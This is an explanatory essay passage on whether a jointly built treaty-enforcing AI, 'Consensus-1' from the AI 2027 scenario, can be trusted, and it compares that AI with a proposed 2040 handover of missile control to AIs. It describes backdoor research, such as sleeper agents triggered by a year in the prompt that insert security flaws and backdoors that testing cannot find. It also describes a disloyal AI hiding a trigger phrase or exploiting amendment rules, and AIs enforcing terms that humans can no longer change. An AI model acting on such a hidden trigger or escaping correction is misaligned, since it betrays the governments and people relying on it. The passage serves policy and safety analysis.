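Joint design lets each side inspect the other's contribution, but it also lets each side tamper with the result. Anthropic's report gives a low rating to the risk that someone has deliberately engineered a model to be misaligned. A company can defend that rating for a model it trained itself, but the rating is harder to defend for Consensus-1, because a hostile state would be one of the developers.

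*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Training a model on examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. A version of Consensus-1 might similarly enforce the treaty faithfully until it received a phrase that only one government knew.

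Finding the trigger could be practically impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will expose. For some simple kinds of model, even someone with all the weights and training data can't find it.

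The two countries could make tampering harder by agreeing on all the data and code in advance, each running the whole training process separately, and checking that they got the same weights. Neither could then substitute altered weights without the other noticing. A backdoor in the agreed data or code would still appear in both copies, and by 2028 in the scenario, AIs would have written most of that data and code.

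A government might accept some of this risk. In the earlier bargaining illustration, racing was worth 0.56 of the prize to the US and 0.24 to China, and a treaty made by loyal AIs gave them 0.66 and 0.34. If a disloyal Consensus-1 would leave the country it betrayed with nothing, the US should sign only if it thinks its chance of being betrayed is below 15%, because 0.66 × 0.85 ≈ 0.56. China could accept a chance of up to about 29%.

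The more a government fears the race, the greater the risk of disloyalty it can accept. If both governments thought that racing had a 50% chance of catastrophe, racing would be worth only 0.35 to the US, which could then accept a 47% chance that Consensus-1 was disloyal. Frightened governments might therefore be right, by their own estimates, to accept an AI that they would otherwise reject. They would still need a way to estimate the chance that it was disloyal, and today's tests offer little basis for that when the AI is smarter than the testers.

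### Rules that nobody can change

A Consensus-1 that worked perfectly might enforce its treaty for longer than anyone wanted. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) asked how long an institution run by AIs could keep the same goals. The goals of human institutions change because people die, change their minds and interpret old rules in new ways. AIs could store exact copies of their goals in many places and use them to correct errors. They could also keep a copy of the original AI to consult when new questions arose, and replace any later version that disagreed with the original.

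Outside enemies might still overthrow such an institution. But if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that this would be good. Consensus-1 comes close to their description, because the two strongest powers create it and give it most of their computing power.

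The commitment is valuable because it is permanent. In Fearon's account, a declining power fears that its rival will grow stronger and demand better terms. If Consensus-1 guaranteed the original terms, the US could let China catch up without expecting such demands later. A Chinese government's promise could not provide the same guarantee, since a future government might break it.

An AI built to enforce a treaty could keep enforcing good terms after they have become bad. The US left the INF Treaty partly because it didn't bind China, but an enforcer built in 1987 would still have held Washington and Moscow to the treaty's missile ban. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 also enforces the division of outer space, which the public could not ask to change because it was kept secret.

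A possible compromise is to let Consensus-1 accept changes that both governments approve. The chips could require a code from each government before running a new version. The two countries could then correct mistakes together without either being able to escape the treaty alone. This would work as long as the governments remained independent. After the Chinese government falls in the slowdown ending, Washington might control both codes and could then use a rule meant to protect China to rewrite the treaty. Disloyal AIs could also use the rule if each government's AI advised it on every amendment.

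An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad treaty, but it would bring back the commitment problem. Each side would prepare for the day when Consensus-1 stopped protecting it, and the side that expected to be weaker by then might act before then. A narrower enforcer, which controlled AI chips but not weapons or power stations, would leave people more freedom but would be easier for a government to switch off.

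### Plan A's handover in 2040

Plan A also gives AIs lasting authority, but much later and over fewer decisions. Astral Codex Ten divides government into a "policy layer", which humans keep, and a "sovereignty layer", which they hand to AIs around 2040. Presidents would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the missiles and would refuse a president who attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear weapons for no reason.

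The argument for this step is that once researchers were very certain their AIs were fully aligned, the remaining dangers would come mainly from people. The deal could still collapse, a country could cheat, or a leader could start a nuclear war. Giving trustworthy AIs the final say would remove those risks.

| | Consensus-1 in the slowdown ending | Plan A's handover |
|---|---|---|
| Date | From August 2028, months after superintelligence arrives | Around 2040, before superintelligence |
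| Preparation | Months of work, mostly by AIs | Years of research by humans and AIs about as able as top human experts |
| Designers | One loyal and one disloyal superintelligence | Researchers and AIs from several companies and countries |
| Powers | Most of the chips in both countries | Final say over decisions such as nuclear launches |
| Whose orders come first | The treaty's, whatever people later want | Humans' on ordinary policy |

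The preparation is the most important difference. In Plan A, researchers keep their AIs in guarded data centres and deliberately build a few misaligned ones, under strict control, to learn how such AIs behave. Astral Codex Ten expects tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. In the best case, this work would produce a new kind of AI whose properties people could prove mathematically, including that it was aligned or at least would accept correction.

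A proof would answer many of the doubts that tests leave open, because it wouldn't depend on fooling the AI about its situation. But it would be only as good as its definition of alignment, and each country would also have to trust the proof for its rival's AIs. China would be safer if an aligned AI controlled America's missiles, but only if China could confirm that the AI would refuse to launch an unjustified attack on any country, including China. In this account, countries may give their AIs different values and let the AIs bargain over conflicts, so a check on one country's AIs wouldn't cover the others.

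The AI would also need rules for cases harder than an unprovoked launch. Nuclear deterrence depends on the belief that a country would strike back, so an AI that refused every launch might invite an attack. A government facing an armed uprising might call its emergency powers lawful while its opponents called them a coup. Researchers would have to settle before the handover how the AI should judge such cases, since a president who could take the missiles back at will would not have given anything up.

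Plan A does not require building superintelligence immediately after the handover. Proving that a superintelligence is safe would be harder than proving it for the AIs that hold the missiles, and Astral Codex Ten would give those AIs until 2100 if they needed it. In AI 2027, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 are already superintelligent when they design Consensus-1, and the governments that have to approve it rely on the same two AIs for advice.
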